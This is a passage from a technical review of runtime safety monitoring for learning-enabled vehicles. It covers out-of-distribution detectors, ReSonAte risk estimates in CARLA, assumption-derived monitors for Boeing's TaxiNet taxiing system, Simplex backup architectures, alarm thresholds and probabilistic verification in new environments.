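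The detector then converts the error into a p-value, the share of the set-aside images with an error at least as large. In one experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos set aside 2,040 images, so if 20 of them had an error at least as large as the new image's, the p-value would be about 0.01. For images from the same source as the training data, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a small value will sometimes occur by chance, but many in a row suggest that the images come from a different source.

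A martingale measures how unusual the sequence of p-values is. Starting from 1, the detector multiplies the total by r × p^(r−1) for each p-value, where r is a number between 0 and 1. With r = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, so three in a row raise it to 125. A p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71, so three in a row lower it to 0.35. For familiar images the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the total has no tendency to grow, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. In practice the detector averages the result over all values of r.

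Consecutive video frames resemble each other, so one odd view can produce a long series of small p-values. Cai and Koutsoukos reduce this effect by scoring either several reconstructions of a single image or a short window of recent images, typically ten. They tested both versions on a simulated car that brakes for a stopped vehicle. The training data contained only light rain, up to 20 on CARLA's scale of 100. In 200 test runs, the detectors caught all 92 with heavier rain, with an average delay of about a second or less, and raised at most two false alarms in the other 108. The search for good alarm thresholds appears to have used the same runs, so these results may slightly overstate the detectors' performance.

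In *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021) compute a p-value for every label a classifier could assign. They train a network to place images of the same traffic sign close together. One of their nonconformity scores divides an image's distance to the nearest example with the candidate label by its distance to the nearest example with any other label. If the nearest "stop" example is at distance 2 and the nearest example of any other sign is at distance 8, "stop" scores 0.25 and the other sign's label scores 4.

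The monitor keeps every label whose p-value exceeds a chosen error rate. It accepts the result if one label remains and rejects the image if several do. If none remains, the image may be unlike anything in the training data. The correct label is missing from the remaining labels at most as often as the chosen error rate, provided the new images come from the same source as the set-aside ones. This guarantee is an average over all images, but the car acts only on those with a single label. If the error rate is 5% and the monitor rejects 20% of images, all the errors could fall among the other 80%, which would raise the error rate for those images to 6.25%.

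### Unfamiliar images and unsafe driving

Cai and Koutsoukos found that unusual images do not always lead to a crash. They tested their detector on images of a road with black lines painted on it to mislead a self-driving car. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. In another experiment, an ordinary speed-limit sign raised the detector's score because the network couldn't reconstruct the sign accurately.

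A learned controller may also cope with unfamiliar conditions. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings the motion differed greatly from the training data, yet the pole stayed up and the cart stayed within its limits. They propose predicting the system's path and checking it for safety violations, instead of monitoring for unfamiliar data.

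The opposite error is more dangerous. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how many of a network's mistakes a perfect out-of-distribution detector would catch. They simulated one with the true labels of which images were unfamiliar. In some tests, the unfamiliar images showed objects the network had never learned, which it is bound to get wrong. Even then, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the mistakes, because the network also makes mistakes on familiar images. The detector missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images showed known objects under changed conditions. It also rejected many correct answers. At one level of added brightness, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, so rejecting every such image would discard about four correct answers for each mistake.

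ReSonAte partly avoids these problems because it measures how the controller performs at each score, instead of treating a high score as a failure. But the measured relation between score and performance holds only for the kinds of unusual conditions in the simulated scenes. If a harmless sign and a blinding sun produce the same score, they also get the same risk estimate. And if the controller makes a mistake on an image that looks familiar, the score stays low and the estimate doesn't rise.

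### Estimated and actual collisions in CARLA

To test the whole method, Hartsell and colleagues used 46 scenes with different amounts of cloud, rain and standing water. They also brightened the camera images, blurred them or blacked out 15–30% of them. The paper mentions 600 runs in its introduction and 608 in its results. For each one-minute run, the researchers compared ReSonAte's average estimated collision rate with the actual number of collisions.

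The car crashed 0.829 times a minute on average, which corresponds to a 56% chance of at least one crash in a given minute. At this rate, the number of collisions varies widely between runs of the same scene, so even a perfect estimate of the rate couldn't predict the count in each run. The researchers therefore grouped the runs by ReSonAte's estimated collision rate and compared averages. They report a strong positive correlation but give no coefficient. Actual collisions rose roughly one for one with the estimate up to 1.0 a minute, above which ReSonAte predicted too many.

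Their other test compares how well the changing estimate and a constant rate of 0.829 explain the collisions. The log-likelihood, which is higher when a model makes the observed counts more probable, was −709.8 for ReSonAte and −740.7 for the constant rate. The paper calls the difference of 30.9 a likelihood ratio, but it is the logarithm of one. Spread over 608 runs, the difference means ReSonAte made the outcome of a typical run about 5% more probable. The comparison unfairly favored the constant rate, which came from the same collisions it was supposed to predict.

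This is good evidence that the estimate is informative about risk, though only modestly so for any single minute. The test is not fully independent, since a few of the 46 scenes seem to have also supplied data for the barrier estimates. A constant rate is also a weak baseline. Hartsell and colleagues didn't compare ReSonAte with a simple formula based on weather and camera faults, so the experiment doesn't show how much the bow-tie contributes.

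The risk calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that feed it are much slower. They raise the time per control cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels three metres in that longer cycle. The out-of-distribution detector accounts for much of the extra load. A lighter detector might help, since one version by Cai and Koutsoukos took about 2 milliseconds per image on their computer.

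Hartsell and colleagues also tried ReSonAte on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The threat is an obstacle that appears less than 30 metres away, and the top event is one that appears within 5 metres. They estimated how effective the barriers are from 350 simulated scenarios. In the run they describe, one thruster's efficiency dropped to 60% after 45 seconds, and the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. The vehicle then redistributed the work among its thrusters, and the estimate fell to 0.15. The estimate moved in the right direction both times, but the researchers had not yet compared their estimates with actual collisions.

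### Searching for risky scenes

Randomly chosen scenes provide plenty of failures to learn from when a car crashes almost every minute, but a car fit for the road would rarely fail in them, so the barrier estimates would be based on only a few cases. Ramakrishna and colleagues therefore looked for faster ways to find risky scenes. Their random neighbourhood search draws scenes at random until it finds a risky one, then tries similar scenes. Their guided Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks scenes where the predicted risk is high or very uncertain.

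They compared these methods with three standard ones, using 250 scenes each. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Search method | High-risk scenes | Search time (minutes) | High-risk scenes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 56% | 309 | 27 |
| Random | 66% | 323 | 31 |
| Halton (evenly spread points) | 71% | 315 | 34 |
| Random neighbourhood | 83% | 332 | 37 |
| Guided Bayesian | 92% | 897 | 15 |

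The guided search found the largest share of high-risk scenes but was the slowest way to collect them. The neighbourhood search was only slightly faster than sampling evenly spread points. However, the two new methods found more varied groups of scenes.

The threshold for "high-risk" was also easy to pass. A scene qualified if it scored higher than 95% of the earlier calibration scenes, and two-thirds of the randomly chosen scenes did, so the new scenes must have been much harsher than the calibration set. The score adds ReSonAte's own estimate to a penalty for traffic violations and route deviations, so the search favours scenes that ReSonAte already rates as dangerous over those whose danger it misses.

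Few of the high-risk scenes led to violations. Ramakrishna and colleagues explain that the controller was well trained and the emergency brake worked well. But ReSonAte is supposed to estimate the success of both these barriers, so the result suggests that it overestimated the risk, as it had in the earlier experiment.

The scenes were still useful for training. After the researchers added 50 of them to the controller's training data, the number of test scenes with violations fell from 11 to 6 out of 80. Some of the 80 were scenes where the original controller had already failed, which favours the retrained one, and both versions still ran red lights.

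### When one fault disables two barriers

Like redundant sensors, successive barriers that share a cause of failure give less protection than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests. Hartsell and colleagues state that they assume independence, but there is reason to doubt this assumption for their car. The controller and the emergency brake use different sensors but act through the same motion software and brakes, so a brake failure would disable both barriers.

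In the earlier example, the two barriers fail with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. If a brake fault disables both barriers 5% of the time, and they are otherwise independent with the same overall failure probabilities, both fail with probability 0.058 instead of 0.02. The collision rate then rises from 0.01 to 0.029 a minute, and the chance of a collision in ten minutes rises from 9.5% to 25%. If the emergency brake failed only when the controller did, the rate would be 0.05 a minute and the chance 39%.

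Testing each barrier separately can't reveal such a fault, because both measured probabilities are correct. The engineers have to test the barriers together or add the shared cause to the state. With a brake-pressure sensor, ReSonAte could set both failure probabilities to 1 as soon as the pressure drops. The CARLA test offers little reassurance about such faults. Its estimates were too high rather than too low, but the faults in it affected only the cameras.

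### What ReSonAte and CoCo need

Ruchkin and colleagues regard bow-ties as the counterpart of CoCo's logical formulas. They point out that a method like ReSonAte needs either joint data from all the monitors or strong independence assumptions. Hartsell and colleagues assumed independence for both the barriers and the conditions that affect them.

| | ReSonAte | CoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Expected accidents per minute | Probability that the proof's assumptions hold |
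| Hazard analysis | Must list the threats, barriers and relevant faults | Helps to determine when each assumption matters |
| Formal proof | None | Required |
| Data | Simulated scenes that include failures | Labelled data for each assumption |
| Joint data | Avoided by assuming independence | Needed only for some ways of combining confidences |

ReSonAte can handle a component that is too complex to verify, because it needs only the component's failure rate under different conditions. In CARLA, it handled a camera network in bad weather, whereas CoCo's underwater experiment did not test degraded images. ReSonAte's output is also easy to extend to a longer journey, as long as conditions stay the same.

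The drawback is that ReSonAte's rate can be too high or too low, whereas CoCo gives a lower bound on safety. ReSonAte also depends more heavily on the hazard analysis. For example, the road-obstruction bow-tie covers only collisions with pedestrians and vehicles, so it leaves out collisions with fallen trees.

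## A taxiing aircraft: deriving an assumption and acting when it fails

Engineers wrote the underwater vehicle's assumptions by hand. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, a program can derive the assumption about the perception network from a model of the rest of the system. Researchers have also used the taxiing task to work out what a vehicle should do once an assumption fails.

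In Boeing's experimental taxiing system, a neural network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres) and the heading error (the angle between its nose and the centreline). A controller uses both estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline to remain on the taxiway. Its heading error must never exceed 35 degrees, because the aircraft would then be hard to manoeuvre back.

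### Deriving the assumption

The method in Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, leaves the network out of the proof. One half of the system consists of the controller and the aircraft's motion, which ordinary verification tools can analyse. The other half consists of the camera and TaxiNet, which nobody can model precisely. The tool analyses the first half and computes what it needs from the second:

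1. Check that the aircraft is safe with perfect perception. This exposes faults in the controller itself, and here it found none.
2. Let the perception half output any estimate at any moment, however wrong, and find every sequence that ends in a failure.
3. Work backwards from the failures to the estimates that make them unavoidable.
4. Hide whatever the monitor can't observe. If several situations then become indistinguishable, treat an estimate as unsafe when it is unsafe in any of them.
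5. Delete the unsafe estimates. The sequences that remain are the assumption.

If the monitor can observe both the true and the estimated positions, the derived assumption is the *weakest* one, meaning that a perception system keeps the modelled aircraft safe if and only if it satisfies the assumption. The model then has no harmless violations, which were one reason CoCo's lower bound on safety could be too cautious.

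### A taxiway with three positions

In the smallest version, the aircraft is on the left, in the centre or on the right, and it points left, straight or right. The centre band reaches 2.7 metres to either side, and "straight" means within about 11.7 degrees. The controller has three commands, and three of the nine possible estimates lead to each:

- Go straight: "centre, straight", "left side, pointing right" or "right side, pointing left"
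- Turn right: "left side, straight", "left side, pointing left" or "centre, pointing left"
- Turn left: "right side, straight", "right side, pointing right" or "centre, pointing right"

(The first line of the published controller code has "left side, straight" where it needs "centre, straight". The text and the published monitor show that this is a slip.)

The aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight, and the table follows the published equations of motion from there. "Fails" means the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

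| True position | Go straight | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | Stays | Left side, pointing left | Right side, pointing right |
| Right side, pointing right | Fails | Right side, straight | Fails |
| Right side, straight | Stays | Centre, pointing left | Fails |
| Centre, pointing left | Left side, pointing left | Fails | Centre, straight |
| Left side, pointing left | Fails | Fails | Left side, straight |
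| Left side, straight | Stays | Fails | Centre, pointing right |
| Centre, pointing right | Right side, pointing right | Centre, straight | Fails |

Suppose the aircraft is in the centre, pointing straight, and TaxiNet wrongly outputs "centre, pointing left". The controller turns right, which takes the aircraft to the right side, pointing right. Now only a left turn is safe. The controller turns left if it receives the correct estimate, but also if it receives the wrong estimates "right side, straight" or "centre, pointing right", so the assumption permits all three. If TaxiNet instead outputs "centre, straight", acting on that estimate would take the aircraft off the taxiway, so the monitor rejects it and aborts before the controller acts.

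The analysis also gives a separate requirement for each position, such as the three acceptable estimates for an aircraft on the right side, pointing right. Engineers can test the network against these requirements one image at a time. The requirements are less strict than demanding the correct answer for every image, and Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses them to help write requirements for its networks.

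### A guarantee from estimates alone

A monitor on a real aircraft can't observe the true position, which is why the aircraft needs TaxiNet. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore derived a second assumption that refers only to the estimates. Its seven states match the seven rows of the table. In the model, the starting position and the commands determine where the aircraft is, and the estimates determine the commands. The monitor is in effect doing dead reckoning, which means working out a position from the starting point and every turn since.

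Even if fog, glare or a deliberate attack makes TaxiNet's estimates arbitrarily wrong, the modelled aircraft never leaves the taxiway. However, the guarantee depends on assumptions about the starting position, the controller and the equations of motion, which need their own monitors. If a crosswind or a patch of ice pushes the aircraft sideways, for example, the monitor's calculated position will be wrong, and the estimates-only monitor has no way to correct it.

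The table also shows how uncertainty about the aircraft's position limits which commands are safe. If the aircraft is known to point straight but might start on the left, in the centre or on the right, "go straight" is the only command that is safe in all three cases, so the monitor would abort at the first attempt to steer. If it might start in any of the seven positions, no command is safe in all of them, and the monitor would abort at once. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that no workable assumption may exist when the monitor observes too little. They suggest getting the true position from other sensors where possible.

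The monitor stays small even as the model of the controller and the motion grows. With three positions across the taxiway, the model has 99 states and the monitor has 7. With 101 positions, the model has 92,709 states and the monitor has 301, and the tool took 82 seconds to derive the monitor on a laptop.

A monitor that guarantees safety by aborting is useful only if it rarely aborts. Păsăreanu and colleagues added TaxiNet's measured error rates to the model and calculated the probability that the assumption would be violated for two versions of the network. The probability approached 1 for both as the run got longer, but more slowly for the more accurate version. The error rates in the paper's appendix give a probability of 8% after two estimates and 49% after ten. Within the model, none of these aborts is a false alarm, because the next command would have caused a failure. But in the model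 the aircraft moves in large jumps and each error is independent of the last, so the percentages are poor estimates of how often a real aircraft would leave the taxiway.

### Measuring the network's error rates

The error rates come from a companion study of the same network, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. It replaces the camera and TaxiNet with a table of probabilities, estimated from 11,108 images for which the true position is known. For the heading, the table is:

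| True heading | Images | Output "straight" | Output "left" | Output "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A probabilistic model checker combines these figures with models of the controller and the aircraft's motion, and calculates the chance of a failure within a given number of steps. For 30 steps, this takes less than a tenth of a second. The size of the network doesn't matter, because the model includes only its error rates.

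The study also adds a run-time guard that checks the activity of neurons in TaxiNet's last layers for patterns that previously accompanied large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. The guard passed 82.1% of the images. Heading accuracy was 76% on those images, compared with 70% on all images, and position accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 62.4%. The calculated chance of failure also fell. But the guard is far from precise, since the published counts imply that TaxiNet had the correct heading in 42% of the images the guard rejected.

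The calculated chance of aborting is very small, but the calculation assumes that each picture fails independently of the others. Under that assumption, the probability of ten failures in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. In fog, the next picture will probably fail for the same reason as the last, so aborts would be much more common.

Sampling error is another concern. TaxiNet never output "right" when the aircraft pointed left, but a true rate of up to about 0.14% is compatible with seeing no such cases in 2,101 images (at 95% confidence). Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the chance of failure but left out transitions that never occurred in the data. The calculation also couldn't go beyond four steps within a two-hour limit.

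The largest assumption is that future images come from the same source as the 11,108. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate TaxiNet results for bright and dark conditions. With the aircraft centred and straight, the network was correct 964 times in bright images and output one particular wrong heading 44 times. In dark images, it was correct 499 times and output that same wrong heading 621 times. A failure probability calculated from bright images is therefore of little use for predicting failures when taxiing at dusk.

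### Estimating the true position

A third study, *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020), comes closer to a confidence monitor because it predicts the aircraft's true position. It uses an unmanned aircraft that follows a runway centreline. The aircraft's network takes images of the same size as TaxiNet's and outputs the same two errors, but it has about 100 layers instead of 24 and the paper doesn't call it TaxiNet, so the results apply to a closely related system rather than to TaxiNet itself.

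The model is a dynamic Bayesian network, which updates the probability of each possible position as new evidence arrives. It divides the runway's width into nine intervals. At each step it combines the previous position, the neural network's last estimates, a separate estimate from 280 decision trees applied to the current image, and the output of an out-of-distribution detector. Its confidence is the probability that the true cross-track error is below 2 metres. It also forecasts six 0.33-second steps ahead, a horizon based on how long the aircraft would take to run off the side of the runway after passing the 2-metre limit.

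The researchers compared the model with the network's own estimates in simulated conditions that neither had met in training. They report sensitivity and specificity, which translate into the share of real departures beyond 2 metres that each caught and the share of safe moments that each wrongly flagged:

| Test conditions | Network: caught | Network: false alarms | Model: caught | Model: false alarms |
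|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 07:30 | 95% | 15% | 100% | 0% |
| Clear, 10:15 | 87% | 17% | 100% | 0% |
| Overcast, 07:30 | 85% | 13% | 100% | 0% |
| Overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 0% | 99% | 20% |
| Clear, 11:45 | 20% | 0% | 80% | 2% |

The last two rows are for a version of the network trained only on clear-weather data. Its own estimates almost never revealed a departure under cloud, while the model detected nearly all of them. The perfect scores in the first three rows warrant caution because the paper doesn't report how many departures they are based on.

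The system treats the claim "within 2 metres" as false once the probability of exceeding the limit reaches 30%. Engineers chose this threshold by judgement, to keep the aircraft from running off the runway without making it stop too often. Asaadi and colleagues designed the model to give all positions equal probability when its inputs are unlike its data. Seven of the nine intervals lie within 2 metres, so the probability of exceeding the limit is then 2/9, or 22%. That is below the threshold, so the aircraft would carry on even though the model has no idea where it is.

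### A trusted backup

The software translates Asaadi and colleagues' confidence measure into a command to continue, slow down or stop. Such responses follow a general pattern called the Simplex architecture. It switches control from an unverified advanced controller to a simpler backup that keeps the system safe, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Zheng and colleagues describe the architecture's purpose as limiting the learned controller's authority, so that the controller acts only while the assumptions behind its behaviour hold.

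In the classic Simplex architecture, engineers prove the backup controller safe in advance. Mehmood and colleagues replace this proof with checks at run time, which allows backups that work well but are hard to verify, including other neural networks. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to the learned controller and to retrain it during operation so that it makes fewer unsafe choices.

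Taxiing suits Simplex because the backup can be as simple as the brakes. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, presents a design by Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker. It ran on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to the Assured Autonomy project page. Three monitors estimate the cross-track error without the neural network:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's velocity over time. It is the preferred source.
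- The computer-vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS fails or becomes less accurate than vision, and its estimate can reset the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate. It is the last resort.

A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The manager's choice depends on where the aircraft is now and where it would come to rest. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. A fourth monitor, an out-of-distribution detector, helps the aircraft resume after a temporary intervention. The engineers generated the selector and the manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the software meets them.

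To test the design, the team used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and tested at 16:00, and another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. The monitors intervened in both demonstrations and kept the aircraft safe. These are individual runs, so they show that the mechanism works but don't establish a failure rate.

Cofer acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that the monitors and the backup must be easier to verify than the network they guard. If conventional software can locate the centreline well enough to check the network, it might also be able to steer the aircraft without the network. The design makes sense if the monitors are too coarse for smooth steering but accurate enough to detect a dangerous error.

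### The switching rule

A response needs a threshold, and the costs of the two possible mistakes determine it. Let p be the confidence that the assumption holds until the next decision. Let h be the probability that a violation causes a failure if nobody intervenes, e the share of those failures that an intervention would prevent, F the cost of a failure and I the cost of intervening. The expected costs are

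Continue: (1 − p) h F

Intervene: I + (1 − p) h (1 − e) F

Intervening is cheaper when (1 − p) h e F is greater than I, which gives the rule

Intervene if p < 1 − I / (h e F)

Suppose running off the taxiway is as bad as 1,000 unnecessary stops, a fifth of violations lead to it, and stopping prevents 90% of those cases. The confidence threshold for stopping is then 1 − 1/(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.994. Few monitors are accurate enough for such a high threshold. On the mountain car, the combined confidence overstated the chance of safety by up to 18 percentage points, so a reading of 0.995 would have been weak evidence that the true chance was above 0.994.

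The rule can also be used to work out how much worse engineers consider leaving the runway than stopping, given the threshold they chose. Asaadi and colleagues' 30% threshold corresponds to I / (h e F) = 0.3. If one in 100 departures beyond 2 metres ended with the aircraft off the runway, and stopping always prevented this, the engineers would be treating leaving the runway as about 333 times as bad as a stop.

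This rule considers one decision at a time, although waiting for the next image is often a sensible choice. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, 2020) treats switching as a sequence of decisions and uses reinforcement learning to decide when to switch. In the paper's experiments, the learned rule performed better than one designed by engineers.

### Why most alarms are false

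Violations are rare in a well-designed system, and this makes even a good monitor's alarms unreliable. Suppose the assumption fails in 1 window of time in 1,000. A monitor detects 90% of violations and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other windows. Out of 100,000 windows:

- 100 contain a violation, and the monitor detects 90 of them.
- 99,900 contain none, and the monitor raises 4,995 false alarms.

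Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real, or 1.8%. In general, with a violation rate b, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f,

P(violation | alarm) = d b / (d b + f (1 − b))

At the same violation rate, about 0.5% of the alarms from Asaadi and colleagues' model would be correct under cloud at 12:15, compared with 3.8% in clear weather at 11:45.

Such a monitor can still be worth having. If an undetected violation is as bad as 1,000 stops and every stop prevents a failure, the total harm over the 100,000 windows is equivalent to 100,000 stops without the monitor and 15,085 with it. But if each window lasts one second, the aircraft stops about every 20 seconds, which is too often for practical taxiing. A crew that gets 55 false alarms for each real one may also start ignoring the alarms.

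Lowering the false-alarm rate increases the share of alarms that are real more than raising the detection rate does. Perfect detection would raise that share only from 1.8% to 2.0%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.09% would raise it to 50%. One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several alarms in a row. If a violation persists and the monitor's errors are independent, two alarms in a row indicate a real violation 24% of the time, and three in a row 85%. But consecutive images look alike, and if half of all false alarms continue into the next window, two in a row are right only about 3% of the time.

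A second monitor that uses a different source of information, such as GPS alongside a camera, brings the same improvement without the wait, as long as the two don't fail together. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of monitor, which check the operating conditions, check for unfamiliar inputs, or check the network's internal behaviour or outputs. They tested this scheme on runway detection during landing and recommend combining the three kinds, which complement each other.

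Knowing the conditions also helps. If violations occur in 1 in 50 windows at dusk, 27% of the original monitor's alarms at dusk are correct. A graded response reduces the harm from the remaining false alarms, since slowing down is less disruptive than stopping and is therefore justified by weaker evidence.

A calibrated confidence reflects the violation rate in its calibration data. In the underwater experiment, a third of the runs had a stuck fin. At that rate, 90% of the alarms from the monitor in this example would be correct. If violations occurred in 1 in 1,000 windows in service, the same monitor's alarms would still have a stated probability of 90%, but only 1.8% of them would be real.

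### The deadline

An alarm is useful only if it leaves time to act. An aircraft that is 2 metres from the centreline and moving at 5 metres per second, pointed 35 degrees away from the line, drifts sideways at 2.9 metres per second. This is the taxi speed in *GUARDIAN* (2026), a study of attacks on this task. If the aircraft can brake at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 6.25 metres to stop and drifts another 3.6 metres sideways while braking. To stay within the 8-metre limit, it must start braking before it is 4.4 metres from the centreline, which leaves 0.84 seconds for detection, the decision to switch and the delay in the brakes.

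The filter makes alarms trustworthy by waiting for three of them, but at intervals of 0.33 seconds this takes about a second, so the aircraft would respond too late. An aircraft that has already slowed to 2.5 metres per second has 3.6 seconds, so it has time to wait. In the switching rule, a late alarm lowers e, the share of failures that an intervention prevents. Both e and the benefit of stopping drop sharply once the last braking point has passed.

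Stopping isn't always safe either. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that an immediate stop can be hazardous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. Similarly, an aircraft that has just touched down needs steering until it has slowed down. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, analyses a hypothetical system for this stage of landing. The system has three cameras, each with its own network and a filter that rejects unfamiliar images. The report classifies both wrong steering information and the loss of steering information as catastrophic, so rejecting the images from all three cameras to avoid wrong information would itself cause a catastrophic failure.

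Darkness could affect all three cameras at once. A network trained on afternoon images had a squared-error loss of 3.3 in the afternoon and 68.9 at night. Even a network trained on all conditions had a loss of 15.7 at night. The backup for a landing aircraft must therefore include a way to steer without those cameras.

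## A camera-guided car in a new environment: is the verified model still valid?

A safety proof based on a perception network's error rates in the afternoon may not apply after dark. Engineers can collect images in the new conditions, but they then have to decide whether the old proof still covers the system. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, calculate the probability that it does. Their method has three steps:

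1. Use data from the original environment to build a model in which every probability has a range instead of a single value.
2. Calculate the lowest chance of safety that any model within those ranges allows.
3. Use data from the new environment to calculate the probability that the new system also lies within the ranges.

The main example is another mountain car, but here a neural network estimates the car's position from a camera image of the scene. The velocity reading is exact. A second network, the controller, pushes the car left or right or lets it coast.

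### From images to ranges

The engineers know the physics and the controller exactly, so all the randomness comes from the images and the network that reads them. They treat these as a black box. They divide the possible positions and velocities into 1,008 tiles, place the car in each tile, and record the network's position estimates for 100 images.

The share of images that produce a given estimate only approximates that estimate's true probability. The engineers therefore calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, which tends to be wider than necessary. If 80 of 100 estimates are correct, for example, the 95% interval runs from 0.71 to 0.87.

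These intervals go into an interval Markov decision process. A Markov chain lists the states of a system and the probability of moving from each state to every other. A Markov decision process also includes choices without assigned probabilities. Here the choice is the car's exact position within its tile, which can affect which tile it reaches next. The interval version replaces each probability with a range.

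The engineers also choose α, the accepted probability that the ranges miss the true values for the original system. The published algorithm applies α to each tile separately. With α = 0.05 and 1,008 tiles, as many as 50 tiles could be expected to have a range that misses, so the algorithm does not establish 95% confidence in the whole model. Dividing α by the number of tiles would fix this but would widen the ranges.

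Like the TaxiNet calculation, the algorithm leaves out estimates that never occurred in the data, although their true probability could be as high as 3% after 100 images. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a construction that overestimates which states the system can reach. It therefore includes some moves that never appeared in the data and gives them probability ranges that start at zero.

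The algorithm may also miss some of the car's possible moves because it works them out from the corners of each tile, and a neural-network controller may choose a different action in the middle of a tile than at any corner. Peper and colleagues report that their models covered all the real trajectories, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the models cover every possible one.

### The worst case within the ranges

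Suppose a car has to notice a stopped vehicle in at least one of two images, and its chance of reading an image correctly is between 0.70 and 0.90. At 0.90, the car is safe with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. At 0.70, the probability is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The guaranteed chance of safety is the lower figure, so 1 − β = 0.91 and β = 0.09.

A probabilistic model checker does the same for thousands of transitions. The worst value isn't always at the bottom of a range, because the probabilities in each tile must add up to 1 and some errors are harmless. Interval models can also let a probability change within its range each time the system returns to the same state, as *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) does. The result covers conditions that vary during a run, provided the probabilities stay within their ranges.

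The calculated bound can be far too low. In both case studies, only about a fifth of the moves that the model allowed occurred in the real system, and the worst-case calculation can include all the others. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) describes the same problem and reduces it by adding limits on the combined probability of reaching certain groups of states.

### One probability in a new environment

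Now the engineers take the car from the example to a new environment. They don't know the probability p of a correct reading there, so they start with a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s correct and f incorrect readings, the posterior is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), whose density is proportional to

pˢ (1 − p)ᶠ

The confidence that the old range still applies is the share of this posterior between 0.70 and 0.90. With 16 correct readings out of 20, the posterior is Beta(17, 5). About 94.8% of it lies below 0.90 and 19.8% below 0.70, so the confidence is 75%.

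| Readings in the new environment | Posterior | Confidence that p is between 0.70 and 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | 20% |
| 16 of 20 correct | Beta(17, 5) | 75% |
| 160 of 200 correct | Beta(161, 41) | 99.9% |
| 10 of 20 correct | Beta(11, 11) | 2.6% |

The second and third rows have the same success rate, but ten times as much data removes nearly all the doubt. The first row comes entirely from the prior, which still has some influence when there are only a few readings.

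### Many probabilities at once

A tile usually has more than two possible estimates, so Peper and colleagues replace the Beta distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, its equivalent for several outcomes. They draw random sets of probabilities from this posterior and calculate the share that fall within all the tile's ranges.

The verified bound covers the new system only if the probabilities for every tile are within the model's ranges. Suppose a model has 50 independent probabilities, each 99% likely to be in its range. The probability that all 50 are in range is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. To be 90% confident in all 50, the engineers need 99.8% confidence in each. To be 90% confident in all of 1,008 tiles, they need 99.99% confidence in each, which takes a great deal of data.

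Peper and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the median confidence over all tiles as 1 − γ. They explain that the minimum is too sensitive to tiles with little data. But their theorem requires the probability that all tiles fit, which can be much lower than the median. If the median over 50 tiles is 0.78, at least 25 tiles have a confidence of 0.78 or lower, so the probability that all 50 fit is at most 0.78²⁵, or about 0.002. Even the minimum would be too high, as the example with 99% shows.

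Requiring every tile to fit is stricter than necessary, since the car may rarely visit some of them. Peper and colleagues suggest focusing validation on the states that matter most in the safety calculation. A bound on the harm from the remaining tiles would make this approach rigorous, but they leave that bound to future work.

### The nested guarantee

If all the ranges hold in the new environment with probability 1 − γ, then there is a probability of at least 1 − γ that the new system completes at least a share 1 − β of its runs safely.

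| Symbol | What it is the chance of | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
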